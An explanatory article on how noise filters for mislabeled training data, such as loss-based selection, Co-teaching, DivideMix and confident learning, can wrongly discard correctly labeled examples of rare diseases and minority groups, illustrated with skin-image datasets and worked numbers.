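# Telling Mislabeled Examples from Rare Ones: How Noise Filters Can Discard Minority Data

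## Mislabeled, rare and hard examples, and how a noise filter works

A classifier is a program that learns to sort things into classes from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs labeled with a disease or scanned pages labeled with a document type. Some of those labels are wrong. A noise filter scores examples for suspected label error, applies a cut-off and acts on the examples it flags, either before or during training. Many filters use a model trained on the same data and flag an example when the model gives its label a low probability. Correctly labeled examples of uncommon things often get low probabilities too, so a filter can discard them along with the mislabeled ones, and the discarded examples may come from the classes and groups that had the least data to begin with.

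A noise filter can discard correctly labeled images of mycosis fungoides, a rare lymphoma of the skin. About 3.6 people per million develop it each year in the United States, according to *Diagnostic Challenges of Early Mycosis Fungoides in Skin of Color*. Its early patches look much like eczema or psoriasis, and the clinical review *Mycosis Fungoides, Sézary Syndrome, and Cutaneous B‐Cell Lymphomas* puts the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis at three to four years. Suppose a hospital photographs such a patch, confirms the disease by biopsy and adds the picture, correctly labeled, to a training set with hundreds of eczema pictures and a few dozen of mycosis fungoides. A model trained on that set may well classify the picture as eczema. If it does, a filter that deletes pictures whose labels disagree with the model's prediction will remove one of the few examples from which a model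 could learn to recognize the disease.

People risk filtering out rare examples because wrong labels are common. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the validation images of ImageNet-1k, the most widely reported test in visual recognition, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that 10.5% of the 400,000 labels in the standard benchmark for classifying documents were wrong. Their check took seven volunteers about two years, so an automatic filter is appealing. Large networks can also memorize wrong labels and so learn features that are useless on new data. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that removing flagged examples can help even when detection is imperfect, because the harm from wrong labels often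 outweighs the benefit of having more data. It is much less clear that removal helps when a class has only fifty examples.

### Four words that overlap

A *mislabeled example* is one whose recorded label differs from its true label. A *rare example* is a correctly labeled example from a class or subpopulation with few members in the dataset. A *hard example* is one that a model fits late in training, with low confidence, or not at all, whatever the reason. Hardness depends on the model as well as the example, so an image that is hard for one network may be easy for a better one. An *ambiguous example* is one for which more than one label is defensible given the evidence.

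The mycosis fungoides picture is rare and hard. It would also be ambiguous if the biopsy report had said only "suggestive of" the disease, as such reports often do. A snake photograph in ImageNet was labeled Saharan horned viper, but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label to sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. The image is ambiguous to anyone who has only the pixels, though its source shows that it was mislabeled.

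By these definitions no example is both rare and mislabeled, but uncommon things do get wrong labels. Fitzpatrick17k, for example, is a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. Among its errors, *GIST* (2023) lists a Sister Mary Joseph's nodule, a sign that an internal cancer has spread to the navel, labeled as stasis edema, a swelling caused by poor circulation. Deleting that picture would remove an error from the stasis edema class but also lose an image of an uncommon condition, whereas correcting the label would keep the image.

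Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, sort hard examples by cause into mislabeled ones, outliers and atypical ones. Outliers, such as an X-ray among skin photographs, do not belong in the dataset, while atypical examples belong but are uncommon. The researchers write that atypical examples are valid and should not necessarily be discarded, and that a practitioner may need to collect more of them. A filter that responds to hardness alone treats all three kinds alike. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues tracked a model's uncertainty during training on a mole mislabeled as melanoma and on a correctly labeled mole that was hard to learn, and found that the two curves were nearly indistinguishable.

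Ambiguity makes even the number of errors uncertain. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers judge whether each label in Fitzpatrick17k was "clearly wrong", and arrived at 32%. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that two dermatologists checked 504 images from the same dataset and found 3.4% mislabeled; 69.0% clearly showed the labeled disease, and most of the rest fell in between. The gap probably comes from who judged the labels and how the question was asked. When three experienced dermatologists reviewed a sample for CleanPatrick, they agreed with one another only moderately on label errors (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67% of the images.

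The image is also not always the right evidence for judging a label. Some dermatology datasets take their labels from pathology. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) declined to correct labels partly because a reviewer judging by appearance could overrule a laboratory result. They also expect such judgments to be more subjective for rare cases, where a filter most needs checking.

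### Predicted probability and training loss

For each example, a classifier produces a *predicted probability* for every class, and these add up to 1. The *training loss* measures how badly that prediction fits the recorded label. In its usual form it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label:

loss = −log(probability of the recorded label)

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.7, and at 0.05 it is 3.0. Training adjusts the model step by step to lower the average loss.

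The loss formula does not include the true label. Suppose the model gives the biopsied picture a probability of 0.05 for mycosis fungoides and 0.80 for eczema, so the loss is 3.0. An eczema picture mislabeled as mycosis fungoides may receive the same probabilities and therefore the same loss. Filters often apply the *small-loss rule*, which treats examples with low training loss as correctly labeled and the rest as suspect. This rule must classify both pictures the same way, so it misclassifies one of them.

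### Rare classes and minority groups

A class with many training examples is a *head class*, and one with few is a *tail class*. The usual measure of how uneven a dataset is is the *imbalance ratio*, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. Fitzpatrick17k has between 53 and 653 images per condition, according to *CIRCLe* (2022), so its ratio is about 12. The document benchmark has classes of almost exactly equal size, so its ratio is close to 1. In practice people compute the ratio from recorded labels, so label errors distort it a little.

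Hong and colleagues describe how methods for imbalanced classes and methods for noisy labels treat high-loss examples in opposite ways. The former treat a high loss as a sign that the example belongs to a tail class and make the model learn more from it, while the latter treat it as a sign that the label is wrong and make the model learn less from the example, or nothing. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports that the losses of correctly labeled tail examples overlap with those of mislabeled head examples.

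A minority *group* is a smaller set of people or examples that share an attribute such as sex, race, age or dialect, and it may cut across all the classes. Fitzpatrick17k labels skin on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest, and *CIRCLe* reports 11,060 images of the three lighter types and 4,949 of the three darker ones. The darker types are the minority even though they have more than seven times as many images as the largest disease class, and there may be only a handful of these images for a single condition. Someone who checks a filter class by class could find that every disease keeps a fair share of its images and never notice that the deleted ones mostly show dark skin.

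Both kinds of shortage can also affect the same image, such as a photograph of an uncommon disease on dark skin. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) pools more than 1.1 million public skin images. The two darkest skin types make up 5.8% of them and children 3.0%, and many rare diseases have hardly any images.

### Score, cut-off and action

A noise filter gives each example a *score* that is meant to rise with the likelihood of a label error. Training loss is the simplest choice. Others include the margin by which the model's output for another class exceeds its output for the recorded one, the number of passes through the data before the model first predicts the recorded label, and the distance to similar examples with the same label.

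A noise filter flags an example when its score S reaches a *cut-off* τ, a rule Pickler and colleagues write as S ≥ τ. A user may fix τ directly, flag a set share of the data, or choose a separate τ for each class. Using one cut-off for all classes rejects valid tail examples disproportionately, according to *CARE* (2026), a method for data with both uneven classes and noisy labels.

The filter then takes an *action* on each example it flags. Deletion is the bluntest, and Li and colleagues choose it "for simplicity". A filter can also replace the label, keep the example but ignore its label, give it less weight in training, or pass it to a person for review. The same score and cut-off can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on the action. If the mycosis fungoides picture goes to a dermatologist who has the biopsy report, the false alarm takes a few minutes of the doctor's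 time. Automatic relabeling is worse than deletion here, because it turns a correct example of a rare disease into a wrong example of a common one.

### The two mistakes

A filter that deletes what it flags can make two kinds of mistake. It can remove a correctly labeled example, which is a *false removal*, or keep a mislabeled one, which is a *missed error*. Classes or groups can be compared by their *false removal rate*, the share of correctly labeled examples in each that the filter removes. The table shows this rate for invented counts, with 600 images labeled eczema and 50 labeled mycosis fungoides.

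| Recorded label | Correctly labeled | Of these, removed | False removal rate | Mislabeled | Of these, kept (missed errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 540 | 27 | 5% | 60 | 15 |
| Mycosis fungoides | 45 | 18 | 40% | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 585 | 45 | 7.7% | 65 | 16 |

This filter deletes two fifths of the correct mycosis fungoides images, although its overall results look respectable. It catches 49 of the 65 errors and deletes 7.7% of all correct images. It deletes more correct images of eczema (27) than of mycosis fungoides (18), but the dataset had far fewer of mycosis fungoides, so the imbalance ratio rises from 12 to about 19.

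The denominator is hard to determine because nobody knows at the outset which labels are correct. Finding out requires *re-annotation*, in which qualified people label a sample again without seeing the old labels or the filter's output.

Where such checks exist, both mistakes are large. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) took the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in a set get wrong and compared them with the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues. Of the 1,833 such images with a settled answer, 61% were mislabeled, against 11.1% of the whole set by Guo's counting method. Unanimous failure is therefore strong evidence of a bad label. Another 26% were correctly labeled but showed several labeled objects, which makes many of them ambiguous. A filter that deleted all 1,833 would discard about 700 correctly labeled images and catch only about a fifth of the errors in the set. Its false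 removal rate over the whole set would be below 2%, but the rate for any single class could be different.

Confident learning, which Northcutt presented in *Confident Learning* (2019), looks for labels that conflict with a model's predicted probabilities. The free software cleanlab implements it. On the document benchmark, Larson and Leach found that 39.7% to 57.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and that it caught 10.5% to 22.8% of the errors. On the skin photographs of CleanPatrick, it ranked a mislabeled image as more suspect than a correctly labeled one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. That is a harsh test because the dermatologists disagreed with one another, though the best method Gröger and colleagues tried still reached only 58%.

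### Kinds of label noise

A filter's performance also depends on how the label errors arose. In *uniform* noise, every example has the same chance of being mislabeled, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In *class-dependent* noise, the true class affects how likely an error is and which wrong label results. Northcutt estimates, for example, that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles are labeled "projectile". In *group-dependent* noise, error rates or the kinds of errors differ between groups, as they would if doctors mistook mycosis fungoides for eczema more often on dark skin than on light.

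Seedat and colleagues found that most tests of these methods had used uniform noise, which researchers can produce by changing labels at random. Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. In the document benchmark, 31.3% of the labels in the letter class are wrong, compared with 1.5% in the resume class. Of the mislabeled letters that Larson and Leach could assign to another class, 84% were memos. They argue that errors of this kind defeat the usual filters, because a model trained on thousands of memos labeled as letters learns to label memos that way and gives the wrong labels high probabilities.

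## Why correct examples of rare classes look like errors

The small-loss rule depends on the order in which a network learns. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research in which networks first learned simple patterns that many correctly labeled examples share, and only later fitted the mislabeled ones. One reason is that each training step lowers the average loss, and a change that improves predictions on a thousand similar pictures lowers it much more than a change that improves one. What the network learns from pictures of trucks doesn't help it predict the label "truck" for a photograph of a dog, so the loss on that photograph stays high until the network has trained long enough to memorize it.

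A filter therefore has to use losses from fairly early in training. Co-teaching, a widely used method, trains two networks. In each small batch of data, each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network learns only from those. The share each network picks depends on the fraction of labels that are wrong (the noise rate), which the user must know or guess.

The rule can work very well. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Co-teaching on about 90,000 images of colorectal cancer tissue in nine classes of similar size. They gave half the images wrong labels, using a model's predictions to choose plausible ones. Most correctly labeled images still had lower losses than the mislabeled ones, and Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labeled images. Near the end of training, its accuracy was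 86.5%, compared with 56.5% for a network trained on all the images. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the network quickly fitted the errors and the method failed.

High loss can be a weak sign of a wrong label even when class imbalance isn't the explanation. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by training a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model whose weights were kept fixed. The losses of correct and mislabeled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%, although a statistical test easily told the two distributions apart. Mislabeled examples had higher losses on average, but the loss of any one example was poor evidence of whether its label was correct.

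### Networks learn head classes first

When some classes have many more examples than others, the patterns that many examples share are mostly those of the common, or head, classes. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* that networks learn to recognize head classes before rare, or tail, classes, and at first tend to classify tail examples as head ones. A correctly labeled tail example then has a high loss for much the same reason as a mislabeled example, because few similar examples share its label.

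Suppose a model is training on 600 pictures labeled eczema and 50 labeled mycosis fungoides, and has so far learned only the sizes of the classes. It gives every picture a probability of 0.92 for eczema and 0.08 for mycosis fungoides. Every eczema label has a loss of 0.08 and every mycosis fungoides label a loss of 2.6, whether the label is right or wrong. A filter that deleted the 50 pictures with the highest losses would delete every picture labeled mycosis fungoides and keep every picture wrongly labeled eczema.

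Real networks get past this stage, but the effect can last. In *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) tested for this in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They removed images to reach an imbalance ratio of 10, added 50% label noise and trained a network for ten passes through the data. Mislabeled images in the largest class tended to have smaller losses than correctly labeled images in the smallest class. Fang and colleagues found that the losses of mislabeled images and correctly labeled tail images overlapped heavily at an imbalance ratio of 100 with 20% noise.

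Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a dataset of about 10,000 close-up images of skin lesions in seven classes of very uneven size, with 20% label noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correct images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correct image of two minority classes, whose losses were higher than those of most mislabeled images. The network's final accuracy on both classes was zero. Such a failure can persist because the network can't lower its losses on a class it never trains on. DISC, a method that selects examples by the model's confidence, also discarded every correct image of one of the two classes.

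Skin lesions might be harder to classify than tissue samples, so the comparison needs a control. Ma and colleagues provided one by removing examples from the tissue dataset until its imbalance ratio was 100. On the original dataset with 20% label noise, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the imbalanced version, it was still better overall but worse on the minority classes. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), which reports tests on imbalanced versions of two simple image datasets, calls the effect of imbalance on such methods "catastrophic".

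Class size is only a rough guide to loss, however. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that some classes are harder than others even when all have the same number of examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on versions of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, in which class sizes were uneven, and it recognized some small classes better than some large ones. A small class may be easy to learn if it looks unlike every other class, but mycosis fungoides resembles other skin diseases.

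### A low probability does not mean a wrong label

Longer training might fix slow learning, but even an ideal classifier gives low probabilities to some correct labels. A classifier is ideal here if its probabilities for each picture match the true shares of labels among the pictures it can't tell apart from that one. If most of those pictures show eczema, it should give mycosis fungoides a low probability for all of them, including the ones that do show mycosis fungoides.

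The classifier estimates how likely a picture is to carry a certain label. A filter needs to know how likely the label is to be wrong, given that the picture carries it. Let x stand for what the model can see in a picture, y for the true label and ỹ for the recorded one. With one head class and one tail class, the classifier estimates P(ỹ = tail | x), while the filter needs P(y = head | ỹ = tail, x). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects them:

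P(y = head | ỹ = tail, x) = P(ỹ = tail | y = head, x) × P(y = head | x) / P(ỹ = tail | x)

The classifier's probability is the denominator. To see what it contains, let q be the share of true tail examples among pictures like x. Let a be the share of the true head examples there that carry the tail label, and b the share of the true tail examples that carry the head label. Then

P(ỹ = tail | x) = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q)

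The first part, (1 − b)q, comes from correct tail labels, and the second, a(1 − q), from errors. The probability that a tail label is wrong is the second part divided by the sum:

P(tail label is wrong | x) = a(1 − q) / [(1 − b)q + a(1 − q)]

The loss depends only on the sum. It does not reveal how much of the sum comes from errors.

A region of similar images might contain 100 true head examples, 2 of them mislabeled as tail, and 30 correct tail examples, so q is 30/130, a is 0.02 and b is 0. The ideal classifier gives the tail label a probability of 32/130, or about 0.25, because 32 of the 130 images carry it. Each of those 32 images has a loss of about 1.4, though only 2 of them (about 6%) are mislabeled. A cut-off at a loss of 1.0 removes all 32, including the 30 correct ones, and keeps the 98 images with the head label, which each have a loss of 0.28. The remaining labels are all correct,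 but no tail examples are left in the region.

The classifier gives the tail label a probability of 0.25. The remaining 75% is the chance that another image from the same region would carry the head label, not the chance that this tail label is wrong. The table varies the invented counts.

| True head examples | Of these, labeled tail | Correct tail examples | Probability of the tail label | Loss of the tail label | Share of tail labels that are wrong |
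|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 30 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 128 | 30 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 94% |

In a region without true tail examples, every tail label is wrong, so high loss reliably indicates an error. The small-loss rule depends on this condition, which is common when the model can distinguish the classes clearly. The last two rows have the same loss, but nearly all the tail labels are correct in one and wrong in the other, so no loss cut-off can treat these two regions differently.

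Changing the score's formula does not help if the new formula uses the same probability. In *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure of how far a prediction is from the recorded label. If two examples have the same label and the model gives that label nearly the same probability for both, their divergences are nearly the same.

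An experiment by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, shows how much the number of errors matters. They swapped 40% of the labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles in CIFAR-10, and cut these four classes to a tenth of the size of the other six, so about 2.5% of all labels were wrong. They then ran INCV, a filter that repeats the kind of selection Co-teaching makes. Of the examples it dropped, 19.2% were mislabeled. That is almost eight times the rate in the whole dataset, so the filter did better than chance, but about four fifths of the dropped examples were correctly labeled. Among the examples it kept from the four rare classes, 29.8% were still mislabeled.

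### Class bias and context bias

A model can also give a correct label a low probability because the picture is unusual for its class. Yi, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, separate this effect from that of class size. They divide what a picture shows into class attributes, written z_c, which make it a member of its class, and context attributes, written z_e, such as background or fur color. For a class k, Bayes' rule gives

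P(k | z_c, z_e) = [P(z_c | k) / P(z_c, z_e)] × P(z_e | k, z_c) × P(k)

The last factor, P(k), is the class's share of the dataset. Yi and colleagues call its effect class bias. The factor before it, P(z_e | k, z_c), measures how common the context is among class members with these attributes, and they call its effect context bias. Ideally, a filter would respond only to P(z_c | k), which measures how well the class attributes fit the label, but either bias can make a correct label look improbable.

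Some invented numbers for the skin pictures show how class size and context combine. Odds are the easiest way to compare the two diseases because the denominator in the formula cancels. Suppose a picture correctly labeled mycosis fungoides shows signs that are six times as common in that disease as in eczema. With classes of equal size and a neutral context, the odds are 6 to 1 for mycosis fungoides, so its probability is 0.86 and the loss is 0.15. If eczema has twelve times as many pictures, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and the loss rises to 1.1. Now suppose the patient has dark skin, and that among pictures with these signs, dark skin appears in 10% of the eczema pictures but only 2% of the mycosis fungoides ones. The odds fall by another factor of five, to 1 to 10, and the loss reaches 2.4, even though the label is still correct and the signs of disease are the same.

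Correcting for class size would bring the odds for this picture back only to 1.2 to 1, because the context bias would remain. Yi and colleagues therefore argue that methods for uneven classes are not enough to make a filter reliable, and their own method, H2E, tries to remove both biases. Context bias could also lead a filter to delete pictures from a minority group within a class, even a large one.

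The same bias can also hide errors. In an example from Yi and colleagues, nearly all the hedgehog pictures in a dataset show spines, so a model learns to associate spines strongly with the hedgehog label. When someone labels a porcupine "hedgehog", its spines make the wrong label seem probable to the model. A tail class is especially prone to this because it has too few pictures for the model to learn which features distinguish the animal from others.

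### Tail classes can have more errors

A filter still should not treat all tail labels as correct, because a low error rate in a large class can add many wrong examples to a small one. Suppose 10,000 examples truly belong to a head class and 100 to a tail class. If annotators mislabel 1% of the head examples as the tail class, they add 100 wrong examples to it, and half of its examples are then wrong. The same error rate in the other direction would move only one tail example into the head class, where it would have little effect.

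More generally, if a share a of the head class receives the tail label and the imbalance ratio is r, the share of wrong labels in the tail class is ar/(1 + ar), as long as all the true tail examples keep their labels. When a is 1%, this share is 9% for a ratio of 10 and 50% for a ratio of 100. The example assumes that all the errors go to one class. If annotators spread the 100 errors evenly over ten tail classes of 100 examples each, about 9% of the labels in each would be wrong.

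Lu and colleagues build their method around this problem. They note that head-class examples mislabeled as a tail class can make that class look larger, so nobody can tell from the recorded labels that it is a tail class. In the example, the true imbalance ratio is 100, but the recorded ratio is about 50, with 9,900 examples labeled as head and 200 as tail. They also criticize earlier methods for assuming that all classes have similar error rates.

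*CARE* also treats tail classes as noisier, but it defines a class's error rate as the share of its true members that carry another label. In the example, every true tail example is labeled correctly, so the tail class has no noise by this definition, even though half of the examples labeled as tail don't belong there. The share of wrong labels among the recorded tail labels matters more for deciding which ones to remove.

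The evidence that rare classes have a higher share of wrong labels comes largely from this arithmetic and from datasets to which researchers added the errors themselves. Real data can be both uneven and noisy. Zhang and colleagues cite WebVision, a collection of web images with 362 to 11,129 images per class and about 20% wrong labels. But a rare class could also have few errors, for instance if only specialists use its label, and Cao and colleagues tested a version of their data in which the rare classes had lower error rates. Re-annotating a rare class is a way to check how many of its labels are wrong.

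### Researchers disagree about losses within a tail class

Studies disagree on whether loss can separate mislabeled from correct examples with the same tail label, which matters because errors in a tail class can be numerous. In a test with an imbalance ratio of 10, Zhang and colleagues found that mislabeled images tended to have clearly higher losses than correct images with the same label, in the smallest class as well as the largest. But Lu and colleagues found the losses of correct and mislabeled tail examples "generally inseparable", and Yi and colleagues found that mislabeled tail examples looked hardly more unusual than correct ones. Wei and colleagues concluded from a test with 50% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100 that losses in tail classes do not reflect the chance that a label is wrong.

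Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition*, noted that the findings of Yi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues contradict each other, and called for more research. They read Cao and colleagues' data as showing that mislabeled tail examples often had the larger losses. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Cao and colleagues emphasize the overlap between correct examples of rare classes and mislabeled examples of frequent ones, which Zhang and colleagues also found. That overlap can exist even when correct and mislabeled examples are well separated within each class.

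The kind of error probably matters too. When researchers assign wrong labels at random, many of the errors are easy to see, such as a truck labeled "frog". The truck does not resemble the real frogs, so a model can give the frog label a lower probability for the truck than for them, even if it recognizes frogs poorly. An eczema picture labeled mycosis fungoides may not look so different from real cases of that disease. A higher imbalance ratio makes the difference harder to learn because the model has fewer correct tail examples. The positive result from Zhang and colleagues is therefore good reason to compare losses within a class when imbalance is moderate and errors are fairly random, but weak support for doing so with a rare disease and its common look-alike.

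### A single unusual example

The hardest case is an example that resembles nothing else in the dataset, because there are no similar images to compare its label with. In the region with 30 correct tail examples, the number of similar images with the same label was evidence that the tail labels weren't all mistakes. If only about 2% of the 100 head examples get the tail label by mistake, errors alone would hardly ever produce 32 tail labels. Yi and colleagues observe that an outlier may have a wrong label, or it may come from a rare class or a rare context.

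The formula's result then depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose one picture is labeled mycosis fungoides, and 1% of eczema pictures get that label by mistake. If one in a thousand pictures like this one truly showed mycosis fungoides, and the rest showed eczema, the odds would be about 10 to 1 that the label was wrong. If one in ten did, the odds would be about 11 to 1 that the label was right. The dataset contains no other pictures like this one, so it can't be used to estimate the true proportion.

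A more elaborate score cannot solve this problem, because the picture, its label and the rest of the dataset could be the same whether the label is right or wrong. Any score computed from them would then be the same too. To decide whether the label is wrong, a filter must assume something about how common such cases are and how errors arise, or use information from outside the dataset, such as the biopsy report for the skin picture.

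## How the cut-off decides which classes lose data

Two filters can rank examples in the same order but remove very different numbers from a rare class if their cut-off rules differ. We can compare these rules on an invented dataset with 10,000 examples of a head class and 200 of a tail class, an imbalance ratio of 50.

### One cut-off for all classes

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of the data, starting with the highest scores. A 10% cut removes 1,020 examples. If it affected both classes equally, the tail class would lose 20. But tail examples tend to have higher losses, and the tail class makes up only 2% of the data, so the cut could remove all of it. If 150 of the 1,020 are tail examples, the tail class loses 75% of its data while the head class loses 8.7%, and the imbalance ratio rises from 50 to about 183.

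Co-teaching applies this rule within each small batch of training data. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, set the share of examples that each network keeps during pass T through the data to

R(T) = 1 − ε × min(T/10, 1)

where ε is the noise rate. The networks start by keeping nearly everything and drop more with each pass, until from the tenth pass on they drop a share equal to the noise rate. The schedule follows the order of learning: early on the networks have not yet memorized the errors, so keeping them does little harm. A dropped example has no effect on that training step, but it gets another chance in the next pass.

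Han and colleagues used batches of 128 examples. In the invented dataset, such a batch would contain two or three tail examples on average, and at a noise rate of 10% each network would drop about 13 examples, so it could drop every tail example in nearly every batch. They write that R(T) depends only on how networks memorize, not on any specific dataset. But they tested it on three standard image sets whose classes are about equal in size, where a single keep-rate is much less likely to remove a whole class.

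Using two networks does not solve this. Networks with different random starting weights are meant to make different mistakes, so that each can filter out errors the other would miss. But both networks see the same few tail examples, so both are likely to give them high losses. This would fit Ma and colleagues' conclusion that methods that select examples by loss or confidence are sensitive to class imbalance.

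### A mixture model fitted to all the losses

Instead of asking for the noise rate, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, estimate the split from the losses. After a few passes of ordinary training, they fit a two-part mixture model, which treats the losses as coming from two overlapping bell curves, one centered on a low loss and the other on a high loss. The fit estimates the center and width of each curve and the share of examples that belong to it. An example with loss ℓ then belongs to the low-loss curve with probability

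w(ℓ) = π₁N₁(ℓ) / [π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two shares and N₁(ℓ) and N₂(ℓ) are the heights of the curves at ℓ. Li, Socher and Hoi call w the clean probability and usually flag examples for which it is below 0.5.

Suppose the low-loss curve has 90% of the examples, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the high-loss curve has 10%, a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Then w is 0.90 at a loss of 1.0, 0.50 at a loss of 1.2 and 0.07 at a loss of 1.4. The mixture in effect sets one cut-off for all classes at a loss of 1.2, so it flags any example whose recorded label is assigned a probability below about 0.30 by the model.

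The term "clean probability" is misleading when classes are uneven. In the earlier example of a region with 30 correct tail labels and 2 wrong ones, all 32 images had a loss of 1.4. This mixture would give each image a clean probability of 7%, although 94% of the labels are correct. If the model has learned the head class but not the tail class, much of the high-loss group may be correctly labeled tail examples.

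The mixture can also fail when the network fits wrong labels too quickly. Li, Socher and Hoi gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 the labels of similar classes. The network soon fitted these errors and most losses were close to zero, so the mixture could not separate mislabeled images from correctly labeled ones. They fixed this by penalizing confident predictions during the first passes through the data.

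DivideMix keeps the images it flags but replaces their labels with new ones predicted by its two networks, which may be no safer for rare examples than deleting them. The method averages the networks' predictions and then sharpens them, which at its usual setting means squaring each probability and rescaling. If the averaged prediction for a correctly labeled tail image is 0.7 for the head class and 0.3 for the tail class, the new training target is 0.84 head and 0.16 tail, so the networks are trained mostly toward the wrong class.

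One remedy is to fit a separate mixture to each class. Zhang and colleagues do this because they found that losses are not comparable between examples with different recorded labels. Wei and colleagues also fit one mixture per class, but they use each example's distance from the center of its class instead of its loss. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) compares four ways of setting cut-offs for another method. Using a separate average for each class gave the highest test accuracy. A single mixture and a single average came next, with about equal accuracy, and a schedule of fixed values did worst. The researchers credit the class-specific cut-offs with making the selection less uneven.

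### A quota for each class

With a quota, the filter ranks examples only against others with the same recorded label and removes the same percentage from each class. A 10% quota removes 1,000 head examples and 20 tail examples from the invented dataset, so the imbalance ratio stays at 50. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* uses this approach, with one selection ratio for all classes. Unicon, one of the methods that Pickler and colleagues describe, estimates a single noise rate from the whole dataset and applies it to each class separately.

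The weakness of this quota is the assumption that every class has the same share of errors. If 100 of the 200 tail labels are wrong, a filter that can remove only 20 tail examples leaves at least 80 errors, so at least 44% of the remaining 180 examples are mislabeled. If all 200 labels are correct, the filter still removes 20 examples.

Real error rates can differ enough between classes to make a uniform quota a problem. In the document benchmark that Larson and Leach checked, 31.3% of the letter labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the resume labels. Removing 10% of each class would leave at least two thirds of the mislabeled letters in the data, and at least 85% of the resumes it removed would be correctly labeled.

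An experiment in *CARE* suggests that accuracy depends on which label errors remain, not just how many. The researchers gave CIFAR-100 an imbalance ratio of 10 and 50% label noise, corrected the labels in several ways and trained a large pretrained image model on each version. A correction that treated all classes alike cut the noise to 24% but raised accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.6%. With different settings, it cut the noise to 25%, and accuracy fell to 76.8%. *CARE*'s correction, which for tail classes requires stricter agreement among its sources of evidence, left 28% noise but raised accuracy to 80.9%.

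The researchers blame the drop to 76.8% on errors that the first two corrections left in the tail classes. However, the drop was larger in the head classes. They attribute this to the part of training that compensates for class size, which can go wrong when the tail labels are unreliable. These methods replaced labels rather than removing examples, so the results may not apply to a quota that deletes examples.

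### Confident learning's thresholds

Confident learning estimates a separate threshold for each class, and it does not need to know the noise rate. It takes the recorded labels and each example's predicted probabilities, preferably from a model that did not train on that example. Northcutt obtains these by splitting the data into four parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other three. The threshold for class j is the average probability of class j among the n_j examples that carry that label:

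t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p_j(x), summed over all examples x with recorded label j

The method then estimates each example's true class, counting it as class j if p_j(x) is at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, it picks the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the example out of the count. It tabulates the counts for each pair of recorded label and estimated class. In an illustration in MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, 56 images labeled fox have a high probability of being dogs. The method flags the examples whose estimated class differs from their recorded label.

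A simpler rule would flag every example whose recorded label is not the class with the highest probability. Northcutt points out that this rule fails when a model is overconfident about one class, because it then assigns too many examples to that class. The thresholds compensate for this because they are higher for classes that generally get higher probabilities.

In the invented dataset, the average probability of the recorded label might be 0.90 for the head class and 0.30 for the tail class. The table shows how the two rules treat four examples. Any remaining probability goes to other classes.

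| Recorded label | Head probability | Tail probability | Highest-probability rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.70 | 0.25 | Flags | Keeps (passes neither threshold) |
| Tail | 0.60 | 0.35 | Flags | Keeps (counts as tail) |
| Tail | 0.92 | 0.05 | Flags | Flags (counts as head) |
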